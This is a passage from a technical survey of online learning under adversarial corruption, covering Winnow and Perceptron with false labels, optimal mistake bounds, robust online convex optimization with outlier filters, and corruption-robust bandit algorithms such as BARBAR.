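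As β nears 1, the number of mistakes that each false label adds to the bound approaches 2, and no deterministic learner can improve on that factor. Suppose two rules disagree about an item. The adversary presents that item 2k + 1 times and always reports the label that the learner did not predict. The learner makes 2k + 1 mistakes, but the rarer label appears at most k times, so one of the two rules is wrong at most k times. A randomized learner can avoid the factor of 2 if the adversary sees its probabilities but not its coin tosses. Hedge, the randomized descendant of weighted majority, reduces the leading factor to 1.

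### Winnow and the price of a false attribute

Weighted majority needs one weight for each rule, which is impractical for large classes. Suppose an email is spam if it contains at least one of 5 telltale words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such rules. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm keeps only one weight per word. It predicts "spam" if the weights of the words in an email sum to more than a threshold. After missing a spam email, it multiplies the weights of that email's words by a factor α greater than 1.

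Winnow has two versions, which differ in what they do after a false alarm. The version described in *Online Learning and Resource-Bounded Dimension* sets the weights of all the words in the email to zero, because a telltale word cannot occur in a legitimate email. With r telltale words among n, it makes at most 2r log₂n + 2 mistakes on clean data, which is 134 in the example. A false label can break it permanently. If Winnow flags a spam email containing all five telltale words and the adversary reports it as legitimate, all five weights become zero, and no later multiplication can raise them.

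The other version, Winnow2, divides those weights by α, so later mistakes can restore them. Littlestone (1991) analysed Winnow under noise in *Redundant Noisy Attributes, Attribute Errors, and Linear-Threshold Learning Using Winnow*. According to *Applying Winnow to Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction*, he proved that, under some assumptions about the noise, Winnow still learns correctly and its bound still grows only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary.

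Auer and Warmuth, in *Tracking the best disjunction*, measure noise in attribute errors. An example's number of attribute errors is the smallest number of attributes that must change for the target rule to agree with the label. If a spammer misspells the only telltale word in an email, the email has one attribute error. A legitimate email labeled "spam" also has one, because adding one telltale word would make the rule agree with the label. A spam email with five telltale words and the label "legitimate" has five, because all five words would have to be removed.

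Their proof tracks a distance between Winnow's weights w_i and the target, where u_i is 1 for telltale words and 0 for the rest:

D = Σ_i [w_i − u_i + u_i ln(u_i/w_i)].

This quantity is never negative. With the threshold set to α ln α/(α² − 1), every mistake lowers D by at least ln α/(α + 1), except that each attribute error can raise it by up to ln α. If the sequence contains A attribute errors and D starts at D₀, the number of mistakes is therefore at most

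(α + 1)(A + D₀/ln α).

With α = 2.4 and starting weights of 2/(5n), Winnow makes at most 3.4A + 3.9r ln n + 1.6 mistakes. In the example, it makes at most 181 mistakes on clean data, and each false attribute adds at most 3.4 to that bound. Relabelling one spam email that contains all five telltale words can add 17.

A smaller α lowers the number of mistakes the bound allows per false attribute towards 2 but slows the initial learning. If the learner knows r and A, it can start the weights at r/n and choose α to balance the two effects. For A = 1,000, this lowers the mistake bound from about 3,580 to about 2,630. A randomized version reduces the coefficient of A to 1, with an expected total of about A + 2√(A r ln(n/r)) mistakes when A is large. Auer and Warmuth also prove that no algorithm can do better than about A + √(A r ln(n/r)), so only the constant in the second term could still be improved.

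A bound based on attribute errors can allow many mistakes per false label when rules contain many words. Suppose that 20 words are all telltale and that their weights have just risen above the threshold. One email with all 20 words and the label "legitimate" can push every weight back below it, and the learner then misclassifies 20 spam emails that each consist of a different one of these words. *On Local Regret* (2012) makes the general point that Winnow2 can make as many as n mistakes for one mistake by the best disjunction. Its test task "Winnow Killer" has 20 variables, and the best rule is wrong in only one of 21 rounds. Auer and Warmuth suspect that a bound based on the number of false labels requires a separate weight for each possible rule.

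They also let the target rule change over time. Their algorithm keeps every weight at or above a small floor, so a word that seemed irrelevant for a long time can quickly regain influence. The algorithm makes on the order of A + Z ln n mistakes, where Z counts the words that enter or leave the rule. The floor also limits how far an early burst of false labels can push down a weight.

### The Perceptron with flipped labels

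The Perceptron learns a linear boundary by adding to its weights, whereas Winnow multiplies them. It starts with a weight vector w of zeros and predicts the sign of w·x for an item x. After a mistake, it adds x to w if the label y was +1 and subtracts x if the label was −1. Suppose every item has length at most 1 and some unit vector u separates the classes with margin γ, meaning y(u·x) is at least γ for every example. Vempala's *Winnow and Weighted Majority* then gives a bound of 1/γ² mistakes, or 100 for a margin of 0.1.

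False labels break the margin condition. The hinge loss measures by how much:

max(0, 1 − y(u·x)/γ).

It is zero for an example on the correct side with at least the full margin, and it grows with the distance by which an example falls short. Let H be the total hinge loss over the rounds in which the Perceptron errs. Each mistake increases w·u by y(u·x), which is at least γ times one minus the hinge loss, so after M mistakes w·u is at least γ(M − H). The length of w is at most √M, because the Perceptron updates only when x points away from the current prediction, and each update then adds at most 1 to the squared length. Since w·u cannot exceed the length of w,

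γ(M − H) ≤ √M.

Solving this for M gives a limit that is itself at most H + √H/γ + 1/γ².

Suppose the adversary flips 20 labels with γ = 0.1. A correctly labeled item can lie up to 1 from the boundary, or ten margins, so flipping its label produces a hinge loss of up to 11. For 20 flips H is at most 220, and the simplified bound is 220 + 148 + 100 = 468 mistakes. Solving the inequality exactly gives 426, compared with 100 when no labels are flipped. If the flipped items lie just one margin from the boundary, each has a hinge loss of only 2, and the exact limit is 170. Flipping the labels of items farthest from the boundary therefore does the most damage, because a false update with such an item moves w furthest in the wrong direction.

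The guarantee weakens steadily as the number of flips grows, reaching 12,100 mistakes with 1,000 worst-case flips, or about 12 per false label. Weighted majority guarantees 2.4 mistakes per false label, but it needs a finite list of rules. *Learning Sparse Low-Threshold Linear Classifiers* (2012) points out that hinge loss can also replace attribute errors in the randomized Winnow bound, since the attribute errors of the best disjunction never exceed its hinge loss.

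### The best possible bounds with k false labels

The tree argument that gives the Littlestone dimension also covers false labels. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) allows the labels on each path to disagree with the best-fitting rule in up to k places. The depth of the deepest such complete tree equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case.

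The learner that attains this bound allows each rule k errors and drops the rule when a label contradicts it for the (k+1)th time. For each possible label, the learner computes how deep a tree the remaining rules and allowances would support after receiving that label, then predicts the label with the deeper tree. With k = 0, this is Littlestone's original learner. Computing these depths is hard in general, so the algorithm serves mainly as a benchmark.

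Against a randomized learner, the adversary chooses each label by a fair coin, which costs the learner half a mistake per round whatever its probabilities are. The best expected number of mistakes is half the average length of a random path, in the tree that makes this average largest. In terms of the ordinary Littlestone dimension L, Filmus and colleagues obtain:

- deterministic learners: 2k, plus a term of order L and another of at most order √(kL);
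- randomized learners: k, plus a term of order √(kL) + L.

According to Filmus and colleagues, Auer and Long's 1999 bound for the deterministic case was (2 + 2.5ε)k plus a term of order (1/ε)log(1/ε)·L, for any ε up to 1/20. As with β in weighted majority, a leading factor closer to 2 makes the second term larger. When k is much larger than L, the best choice of ε gives an excess over 2k of order √(kL log(k/L)), so the 2023 result removes the logarithm.

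For a finite list of N rules, a counting argument gives concrete numbers. If an adversary can force d mistakes on every deterministic learner, each of the 2^d possible label sequences must agree with some rule in all but k places or fewer. One rule can account for at most C(d,0) + … + C(d,k) sequences, where C(d,i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of d. Therefore

2^d ≤ N[C(d,0) + … + C(d,k)].

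For N = 1,000 and k = 10, the largest possible d is 40. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and co-authors achieved this bound in the 1990s with the binomial weights algorithm. The lower bounds below hold when the N rules can disagree in every possible way, as independent experts can.

| N = 1,000 | k = 0 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving with restarts | 9 | 109 |
| Weighted majority, β = ½ | 24 | 48 |
| Binomial weights | 9 | 40 |
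| Lower bound, deterministic | 9 | 29 |
| Best 1997 bound, randomized (expected mistakes) | 5 | 23 |
| Lower bound, randomized (expected mistakes) | 4.5 | 14.5 |

Randomization can at most halve the number of mistakes, and the developers of binomial weights asked whether it always does so, up to an additive constant. Filmus and colleagues show that it does not. With two rules that always disagree, the best deterministic learner makes 2k + 1 mistakes and the best randomized learner makes k + (k + ½)C(2k,k)/4^k on average. For k = 10 these are 21 and 11.85, and for k = 1,000 they are 2,001 and about 1,018. The randomized learner's excess over half the deterministic number grows like √k, so no constant bounds it.

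The adversary can also force these mistakes quickly. Filmus and colleagues prove that if the best randomized learner makes M* mistakes on sequences of unlimited length, a sequence only slightly longer than 2M* rounds is enough to force nearly all of them, so the learner does hardly better than guessing during those rounds.

The optimal learner needs to know k. To remove this requirement, Filmus and colleagues run one copy for every possible k and combine the copies with the experts algorithm Squint. The mistake bound of this corruption-agnostic learner still includes k plus a term of order L, but the √(kL) term grows by a factor of roughly the square root of a logarithm. They leave open whether this extra factor is necessary when k is unknown.

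### Agnostic online learning

Agnostic online learning puts no limit on k. The learner does not assume that any rule is nearly correct, and tries to make only a few more mistakes than the best rule in the class. The number of extra mistakes is its regret, with the rules as the fixed actions.

No deterministic learner can keep this regret small if the class contains two rules that disagree about an item. An adversary can present that item T times and contradict every prediction. The learner then makes T mistakes while one of the two rules makes at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. Thomas Cover made this observation in 1965. A deterministic guarantee of 2k mistakes is also uninformative if the best rule is wrong a quarter of the time, because it then allows mistakes half the time, the same rate expected from random guessing.

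Randomized learners can achieve sublinear regret whenever the Littlestone dimension L is finite. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and co-authors showed in 2021 that the optimal regret over T rounds is of order √(TL) + L. Filmus and colleagues refined this to √(kL) + L, where k is the number of mistakes the best rule makes. For L = 10, a million rounds and k = 1,000, the first expression is about 3,170 and the second about 110, ignoring constants.

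## Online convex optimization when some rounds are outliers

Online convex optimization is the standard model for learners that adjust a vector of numerical parameters, such as the weights of a spam filter or the coefficients of a price forecast, instead of choosing from a list of rules. In each round the learner picks a point w_t from a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The environment then reveals a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function f_t, and the learner incurs the loss f_t(w_t). Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed point u. Expert advice is the special case in which w_t is a probability distribution over experts, and the Perceptron's hinge loss is one possible f_t.

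The usual method is online gradient descent. The gradient g_t of the loss at w_t points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the learner steps the opposite way:

w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − η g_t).

Here η is the step size, and Π returns the learner to the nearest point of the set if the step has left it. To bound the regret, we can track the squared distance from w_t to u. Each step changes it by at most −2η g_t·(w_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖², and convexity makes g_t·(w_t − u) at least as large as the regret of that round. If the set has diameter D and no gradient is longer than G, summing over T rounds gives

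regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

which equals DG√T when η = D/(G√T). With D = G = 1 and a million rounds, that is 1,000.

This bound holds for any sequence of losses, but only because G limits the influence of each round. A single enormous gradient, say from a faulty sensor, can move the learner to the far side of the set. Ordinary steps cover at most D/√T, so returning may take 1,000 rounds when T is one million. Many practical methods use a step size such as D/√(2Σ‖g_s‖²), which doesn't require G in advance and shrinks as gradients accumulate. These methods can recover even more slowly. If the first gradient has length one million and the rest have length 1, every later step is shorter than D/1,400,000, so a million rounds are not enough to cross the set.

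### Scoring the learner on the honest rounds

To study such cases, van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, defined robust regret. Let S be the set of rounds that are not outliers, with at most k rounds left out. Then

R_T(u, S) = Σ_{t in S} [f_t(w_t) − f_t(u)].

Outlier rounds do not count towards this score, so they can hurt the learner only by moving it to a bad point before an honest round. Their gradients may have any length. Below, G is the length of the longest honest gradient.

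A learner that knew G could clip every gradient, shortening any longer than G to length G. Its regret over all rounds, measured with the clipped gradients, would then be at most DG√T. Each outlier contributes at least −DG to that total, so the regret on the honest rounds would be at most DG(√T + k). However, the learner usually does not know G, and it cannot estimate G by the length of the longest gradient so far, because that gradient may be an outlier.

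### How the filter sets its threshold

The filter that van Erven and his co-authors proposed needs only k, an upper bound on the number of outliers. It keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradient norms so far, initially all zeros. When a gradient arrives, the filter does the following:

1. If the new gradient is longer than the smallest entry in the list, its length replaces that entry.
2. If the gradient is longer than twice the smallest entry now in the list, the filter discards the round and the learner stays where it is.
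3. Otherwise the filter passes the gradient to online gradient descent, or to any other algorithm that adapts to the gradient lengths it receives.

The table follows the filter through eight rounds with k = 2. Rounds 3 and 7 are outliers, which the filter does not know.

| Round | Gradient length | List after the update | Twice the smallest entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0, 0, 1.0 | 0 | discard |
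| 2 | 0.8 | 0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0 | discard |
| 3 | 50 (outlier) | 0.8, 1.0, 50 | 1.6 | discard |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0, 1.2, 50 | 2.0 | pass |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.2, 3.0, 50 | 2.4 | discard |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.8, 3.0, 50 | 5.6 | pass |
| 7 | 5.0 (outlier) | 3.0, 5.0, 50 | 6.0 | pass |
| 8 | 2.0 | 3.0, 5.0, 50 | 6.0 | pass |

The filter mistakenly discards three honest gradients and passes the outlier in round 7. The proof shows that neither kind of mistake adds much to the regret.

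Because the list has k + 1 entries and there are at most k outliers, at least one entry comes from an honest round (or is still zero). The smallest entry is therefore at most G, and no gradient that passes is longer than 2G. In the example, G is 3.0, so no gradient longer than 6.0 could have passed. Each outlier that passes can distort the regret of the underlying algorithm by at most 2DG.

For the discarded honest rounds, consider first those with gradients between G/2 and G in length. Once the filter has discarded k + 1 gradients in this range, every entry in the list is above G/2, so the threshold is above G and the filter never discards a gradient from this range again. The same argument limits the range from G/4 to G/2 to k + 1 discards, and so on down. The lengths of all discarded honest gradients therefore add up to at most

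(k + 1)G(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2(k + 1)G,

and the regret on those rounds is at most D times this sum. In the example the discarded honest lengths add up to 4.8, and the limit is 18.

The factor of two in the threshold keeps this sum finite. Without it, the filter would discard every round if each uncorrupted gradient were slightly larger than the last.

With online gradient descent as the underlying algorithm, the robust regret is at most

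2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2).

For a million rounds and D = G = 1, the bound is 2,004 without outliers, 2,424 with 100 and about 6,070 with 1,000. Up to about √T outliers therefore leave the order of the bound unchanged. The paper also considers running a separate learner for every possible set of honest rounds and combining the learners as experts. Even if all losses lay in a known range, this would add a term of order √(kT log(T/k)), or roughly 30,000 for k = 100. The term is this large because k multiplies T inside the root.

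The filter fails if k is too low. In the example, three gradients of length 50 would fill the list, and the filter would pass the third of them and any later gradient up to length 100.

### Why k outliers must cost order k

Van Erven and his co-authors prove that no algorithm can avoid robust regret proportional to k. In their construction, the learner chooses a number w between −W and W, and a fair coin decides whether each round's loss is Gw or −Gw. After the first k rounds, the adversary tosses another coin to decide whether all the Gw rounds or all the −Gw rounds among those k are outliers. About k/2 rounds remain, and the same end of the interval minimizes the loss in all of them. The best fixed point has loss −GW in each of these rounds, while the learner, who could not predict the coins, has an average loss of zero. The expected robust regret is GWk/2, or DGk/4 since D = 2W.

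The losses in this construction are independent draws from one distribution, so independence alone does not remove the extra regret caused by outliers. The adversary changes no data and only decides afterwards which rounds count. The construction works like the two-arm lower bound of Gupta and colleagues.

Strong convexity means that every loss curves upwards at a rate of at least σ in all directions. Without outliers, it reduces the regret from order √T to order log T, because the learner can settle quickly near the best point. It does not help the learner decide which rounds are honest. The lower bound uses a loss of σ/2 times the squared distance to a target, which for the first k rounds is W or −W by coin toss. Whether the adversary counts the W rounds or the −W rounds as honest, the learner's expected regret is at least G²k/(16σ). The filter's upper bound for strongly convex losses is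 of order (log T + k)/σ, treating gradient lengths as constants. Outliers therefore do relatively more harm under strong convexity, where the bound keeps its order with only about log T of them, instead of √T.

If outliers arrive at a constant rate ε, the excess loss per round never vanishes, just as with malicious noise in batch learning. Van Erven's group show this for independent samples in which a fraction ε comes from an arbitrary other distribution. On uncorrupted data, the expected loss of the average of the learner's points exceeds the minimum by at most 12DGε, plus terms that shrink like 1/√T. An excess of order DGε is unavoidable, because if gradients of +G and −G each appear with probability ε and the rest are zero, the learner cannot tell which of the two is corrupt.

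### Outliers in an extreme quantile

The lower bound relies on outliers that cannot be distinguished from the other rounds. Van Erven and colleagues therefore consider a case in which the gradients are independent draws from one distribution, and a round is an outlier exactly when its gradient is longer than G_p, the length that a gradient stays below with probability p. With p = 0.95, five per cent of rounds are outliers on average, so their expected number grows in proportion to T.

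The learner knows p but not G_p. It could estimate G_p by the length that 95 per cent of past gradients stayed below, but this estimate is sometimes too high, and a single outlier of unlimited length could ruin the underlying algorithm. The filter therefore uses a lower percentile, with a safety margin of about √(2p(1−p) ln(1/δ)/t) in round t, and sets the failure probability δ to 1/T². For a million rounds, it passes gradients below roughly the 93.3rd percentile of past lengths in round 10,000 and below the 94.8th at the end. With high probability it never passes an outlier, but it also rejects honest gradients whose lengths fall between its threshold and G_p. The probability of such a rejection shrinks like 1/√t, so the expected number over T rounds is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

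The expected robust regret is at most that of the underlying algorithm on pT honest rounds, plus

DG_p(4√(2p(1−p)T ln T) + (13/3)(ln T)² + 3).

For p = 0.95, a million rounds and D = G_p = 1, this extra term is about 5,400, and online gradient descent adds about 1,950. The expected number of outliers is 50,000. An adversary who could pick that many outliers freely could force any learner to have an expected regret of at least 12,500.

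The assumption is strong because a false gradient of ordinary length counts as uncorrupted, so the learner has no protection from an attacker who sends only such gradients. The result is better suited to sensor glitches and naturally extreme data. It also extends to losses that depend on a feature vector, such as the hinge loss. For these losses, only the feature vectors need to be independent draws, an outlier is a round with an unusually long feature vector, and an adversary may choose the labels.

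### When the number of outliers is unknown

Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, removed the need to know k for strongly convex losses. Their algorithm replaces each loss f by

−a log(e^{−f/a} + b),

where a and b are positive constants. This has the same minimum as f but levels off where f is large. In a gradient step, it multiplies the original gradient by e^{−f/a}/(b + e^{−f/a}). With a = b = 1, a round with zero loss gets weight 0.5, a loss of 1 gets 0.27, and a loss of 10 gets 0.00005. Rounds that look very wrong to the learner hardly move it.

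Regret is measured against each round's own best point. On a bounded set, the regret bound is of order √(VT) + k, where V is the total distance the best point travels. One constant factor in the bound is 1 + be^{B/a}, where B is the largest loss on an honest round. With B = 10 and a = b = 1, that factor is about 22,000. A larger a reduces this factor but weakens the protection against outliers. The bound also grows with how far the adversary can move the best point of a corrupted round, whereas the guarantee for the length filter does not depend on the size of the outliers.

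Barik's group tested their algorithm against the length filter and plain online gradient descent, on a regression task with 100,000 rounds and a classification task with 10,000. They ran the filter with the true k and with an estimate of 0.75k. Without outliers, their algorithm had by far the highest regret because it learns slowly at first. As the number of outliers grew, its regret stayed roughly the same up to k = T^{2/3} (about 2,150 outliers in the regression task), while the other methods got significantly worse. With a quarter of all rounds corrupted, every method's regret kept rising.

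These experiments do not include the attack that the length filter was designed to stop. In the classification task, the adversary flipped labels, which reverses the direction of a hinge-loss gradient but makes it no longer than the gradient from a mistake on honest data. In the regression task, it replaced the responses with random numbers between 0 and 1, well within the range of honest responses. A filter based only on length will let most such gradients through. The experiments do suggest that once the learner fits the honest data well, the size of the loss can be a better sign of corruption than the length of the gradient.

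### Why unbounded domains are fragile

Many models, such as ordinary logistic regression, put no limit on their parameters, so there is no diameter D and the goal becomes a regret of about ‖u‖G√T against every point u. Without corruption, algorithms that achieve this up to logarithmic factors have existed for years. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, were the first to study the problem with corrupted gradients, as far as they know. They measure regret with the true gradients of all rounds, including the corrupted ones. Their k can be the number of corrupted gradients or the total size of the changes to the gradients, divided by G.

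On a bounded set, a small amount of corruption does little harm. If the adversary changes each of k gradients by at most G, an algorithm that ignores the corruption loses at most kGD extra, because it is never further than D from u. An unbounded learner has no such limit on its distance from u, and it must be able to move away from the origin exponentially fast to reach distant points in time. One family of algorithms works like a gambler who stakes a fraction of her money in each round. If she staked half every time, 20 false wins in a row would multiply her stake by about 3,300, and her first true loss would be enormous.

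Zhang and Cutkosky simulated a standard betting algorithm of this kind on the loss |w − 1| for 400 rounds and reversed the sign of the gradient in rounds 300 to 319. The learner's point moved away from 1 exponentially fast during those rounds, and its regret was high. They then increased the number of corrupted rounds k from 20 to 70, with T = k² rounds in total, and the ratio of regret with corruption to regret without it kept growing.

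### Reaching ‖u‖G(√T + k)

When the learner knows G, Zhang and Cutkosky's algorithm clips every gradient to length G. The remaining corruption can add about kG times the learner's greatest distance from the origin to the regret. To cancel this, the algorithm adds a penalty to each round's loss. Over all rounds, the penalties on the learner's own points must total at least kG times its greatest distance, but the penalties on a fixed comparator u must total at most about kG‖u‖. A penalty proportional to distance fails the second requirement, because the penalty on u would be added in all T rounds.

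Their penalty has a power p = ln T of the distance in the numerator and, in the denominator, a term that grows with the distances the learner has already reached. The sum of the penalties on the learner's points then behaves like

(‖w_1‖^p + … + ‖w_T‖^p)^{1/p}.

For such a high power, this is close to the largest single distance. It exceeds that distance by at most a factor of T^{1/ln T} = e, which happens when all T distances are equal. The learner is therefore penalized mainly for going further out than before, and a fixed u incurs only about 1/T of its total penalty in each round, up to logarithmic factors.

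One difficulty remains. The penalty is steep, with a slope of order kG, and an algorithm that treated it as part of an unknown loss would have a regret of order k‖u‖G√T. The learner knows the penalty before it moves, however, so it can take the penalty into account exactly and estimate only the gradients. With a version of mirror descent, a generalization of gradient descent, that does this, the regret is at most of order

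εG + ‖u‖G(√T + k),

up to logarithmic factors, where ε is a small constant the user picks. Against u = 0 the regret is only about εG for any k, provided the algorithm has a correct upper limit. If the origin represents a safe default, such as leaving a system as it is, corruption cannot make the learner much worse than that default.

The dependence on k is the best possible, because an adversary can report the first k gradients as zero when the true gradients all point in the direction that the later gradients favour overall. The learner gets no information from these rounds and loses about k‖u‖G against a point u on the other side.

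### The extra cost of not knowing G

A learner that does not know G cannot clip correctly or set the size of the penalty. To clip, Zhang and Cutkosky use a threshold that starts low and doubles each time k + 1 gradients have exceeded it. At most k gradients can be longer than 2G, so the threshold never goes above 4G unless it started higher. This filter needs only a counter, while van Erven and colleagues' filter stores k + 1 numbers.

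For the penalty they add a term that grows with the square of the distance. A quadratic eventually exceeds any straight line, whatever its slope, and so

G‖w‖ − α‖w‖² ≤ G²/(4α)

for every w. The error that the learner cannot cancel is then limited by G² and not by its distance. A quadratic penalty in every round would cost u far too much, so the algorithm applies it only when clipping signals that the threshold was too low, or when the learner's distance from the origin has roughly doubled. The resulting regret has an extra term of order (‖u‖² + G²)k.

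This term can dominate. With a million rounds, k = 100, G = 1 and a best point at distance 100 from the origin, the bound for known G is 110,000 and the extra term is about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Different settings of the same algorithm reduce the regret at the origin from order kG² to kG + G², but make the term in ‖u‖² grow with k². Zhang and Cutkosky note that an extra ‖u‖² + G² is unavoidable even without corruption, and leave open whether k has to multiply it.

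### Heavy-tailed noise and inferred objectives

Two lines of work from 2026 show how much the cost of an outlier depends on the rest of the problem. In stochastic optimization, the learner minimizes one fixed function from noisy gradients. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) treats noise so heavy-tailed that honest gradients are occasionally very long, and an adversary who may inspect and replace up to q gradients. If the noise has finite variance σ² and the search starts at distance R from the minimum, the main error term of the final point is of order

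σR√((ln(8/δ) + q)/T),

where δ is the allowed failure probability. With a million gradients and δ = 0.01, replacing 1,000 of them makes this term about twelve times larger. With gradients of bounded length, the same 1,000 would only double DG(√T + k)/T. The algorithm has to clip at a high threshold here, about 31σ or more in this example, to keep most of the honest noise intact, so each false gradient can do more damage.

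In online inverse optimization, the learner recommends an action in each round, sees what an expert does, and tries to infer the expert's hidden objective. For example, a navigation app might learn a driver's preferences from the routes she takes. A round is corrupted if the expert's choice is worse, by the expert's own objective, than the learner's recommendation. Without corruption, the regret stays bounded no matter how many rounds there are.

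*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) restarts the learner whenever the expert's choices contradict each other. With d features and k corrupted rounds, this gives regret of order (k + 1)d log d for a certain class of action sets, without the learner needing to know k. The bound is multiplicative, like that of halving with restarts. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) obtains an additive bound of order d + k on the regret over rounds with legitimate feedback, using a step parameter that depends on the amount of corruption. Ignoring constants, when d = 50 and k = 100, the additive bound is 150 and the multiplicative bound is about 20,000.

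## Bandit algorithms that widen confidence intervals, subsample or revisit rejected arms

Active arm elimination permanently drops an arm after a few hundred pulls. As a result, in the two-arm example (means 0.9 and 0.5, a million rounds, δ = 0.01), 285 units of corruption cause a loss of about 399,900. Researchers have repaired the algorithm by making it wait longer before eliminating an arm, running copies of it on random subsets of the rounds, and letting it try rejected arms again. The guarantees below hold against a weak adversary, and losses are clean pseudo-regret unless otherwise stated.

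### Widening the intervals by a known budget

If the learner knows an upper limit on C∞, one extra term is enough. False rewards that total at most C∞ can shift the average of n pulls by at most C∞/n, so Lykouris and colleagues add that amount to the half-width of the confidence interval:

w(n) = √(ln(2KT/δ)/n) + C∞/n.

The interval then contains the true mean with high probability whatever the adversary does within its budget, and the algorithm never drops the best arm. As in the uncorrupted case, a worse arm with gap Δ goes at the latest when w(n) falls below Δ/4. The square-root term is below Δ/8 after 64 ln(2KT/δ)/Δ² pulls, and C∞/n is below Δ/8 after 8C∞/Δ pulls. Each pull costs Δ, so the arm adds at most 64 ln(2KT/δ)/Δ + 8C∞ to the regret. (The theorem in the paper has C∞/Δ in place of C∞, but Lykouris and his co-authors remark that the division by Δ is unnecessary.)

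Suppose C∞ = 300 in the two-arm example. With the paper's constants, the algorithm pulls the worse arm at most (36 ln(2KT/δ) + 6C∞)/Δ² times, or about 15,700 times, for a regret near 6,300. Solving w(n) = Δ/4 directly gives a tighter worst case of 6,620 pulls and a regret of 2,650. If the adversary uses its 300 units to set the better arm's first 333 rewards to zero, and the other rewards average out to the true means, the algorithm drops the worse arm after pulling it about 3,580 times, for a regret of about 1,430.

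Even with no corruption, the wider intervals delay the worse arm's elimination to about 2,640 pulls and raise the loss from 198 to about 1,060. The guarantee no longer holds if the true corruption exceeds the assumed limit, although the algorithm does not fail immediately. An adversary who reported the better arm's rewards as 0 and the worse arm's as 1 would need about 1,200 units of corruption, four times the limit, to get the better arm dropped.

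The term 8C∞ appears once for every worse arm, so the total grows as K·C∞. Gupta and colleagues avoid this when the corruption budget is known. Their version of arm elimination works in epochs, blocks of rounds in which each arm's probability of being played stays fixed. Each epoch is long enough that the whole budget could shift an average only slightly, and the extra rounds go to the arm with the best record so far, where they probably add no regret. The corruption then adds only O(C∞) to the regret.

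### Running slow copies beside a fast one

Lykouris and his co-authors wanted an algorithm that loses little on clean data and does not need to know the corruption budget. Their main device is subsampling. Suppose a copy of arm elimination runs only in a random fraction 1/C∞ of the rounds. A weak adversary must fix its false rewards before the learner draws those rounds, so on average only one unit of corruption out of C∞ reaches the copy. With probability 1 − δ, the copy receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units, or about 7.6 for δ = 0.01. It therefore needs to widen its confidence intervals by only a logarithmic amount, whatever C∞ is.

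Such a copy learns slowly, since with C∞ = 300 it gets about 3,300 of a million rounds. The multi-layer race combines slow copies with fast ones. It runs about log₂T copies, called layers, which makes 20 for a million rounds. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It draws layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ, and gives any leftover probability to layer 1.
2. It plays the arm that this layer has played least among those the layer still keeps, and updates only this layer's averages.
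3. If the layer's intervals now separate two arms, it removes the worse one from this layer and from every faster layer.

If the chosen layer has no arms left, the learner plays a surviving arm from the fastest layer that still has one. All layers use the half-width √(Λ/n) + Λ/n, where Λ = ln(4KT log T/δ) is about 23.5 in the example.

The learner does not need the budget because some layer is slow enough for any value of it. Let ℓ* be the fastest layer with 2^ℓ* ≥ C∞. It receives about one unit of corruption, so it correctly eliminates an arm with gap Δ after N pulls, where N is of order ln(KT/δ)/Δ². The layer divides its rounds equally among at most K arms, so those N pulls take up to KN of its rounds. It gets at least one round in 2C∞ on average, so the elimination comes after at most about 2C∞KN rounds. Until then, the corrupted faster layers may play the bad arm every time. At a cost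 of Δ per round, the loss is at most of order

2C∞·K·N·Δ, or K·C∞·ln(KT/δ)/Δ.

The layers slower than ℓ* receive even less corruption. Each of them loses only the usual ln(KT/δ)/Δ, and there are at most log T of them. A guarantee for individual runs costs one more logarithm, because layer ℓ* may have to wait unusually long for its turns. Summed over the worse arms, the regret is at most of order

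Σ_i [K·C∞·ln(KT/δ) + ln T]·ln(KT/δ)/Δ_i.

The corruption budget C∞ multiplies K and every 1/Δ_i in this bound. Lykouris et al. show that, for each arm, C∞ can be replaced by the larger of that arm's total corruption and the best arm's. False clicks on one advertisement therefore do not raise the bound for the others unless that advertisement is the best one.

The formula gives no useful bound for the two-arm example. With C∞ = 300 and constants ignored, its first term is about 550,000, but a learner that always played the worse arm would lose only 400,000. The algorithm does much better than that against the simple attack. If the adversary sets the better arm's reward to zero in every round, layer 1 drops that arm after about 2,190 rounds, by which time the adversary has used about 1,970 units of corruption instead of 285. Layer 2 has received only half as many false rewards by then, too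 few to make it drop the better arm. If the adversary stops there, layer 2 eliminates the worse arm at around round 14,000, which corrects layer 1, and the learner has lost about 4,000 by that point. On clean data, however, every layer has to identify the worse arm from its own samples and loses about 320 doing so, for a total of about 3,300, compared with 198 for plain arm elimination.

### BARBAR

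The algorithm of Gupta and his co-authors never eliminates an arm. They named it BARBAR, for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs and keeps an estimated gap D_i for each arm, which starts at 1. Epoch m proceeds as follows:

1. Set n_i = λ/D_i² for every arm, with λ = 1024 ln(8K log₂T/δ), and let N be the sum of the n_i.
2. For N rounds, draw arm i with probability n_i/N.
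3. Divide the total reward from arm i by n_i to get its average r_i.
4. Let r* be the largest value of r_i − D_i/16, and set the new D_i to r* − r_i, or to 2^−m if that is larger.

The arms that look best have the smallest allowed gap, 2^−m, so their number of pulls quadruples from one epoch to the next. An arm that looks bad still gets λ/D_i² pulls in every epoch. If it looked bad only because of false rewards, these pulls reveal the mistake.

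False rewards in an epoch of length N can shift any arm's average by at most about 2C/N, where C is the corruption in that epoch, even if the learner rarely plays that arm. If the learner plays an arm with probability 0.01, it sees about 1 per cent of the arm's false rewards and about 1 per cent of its honest ones, so the proportion of false rewards is unchanged.

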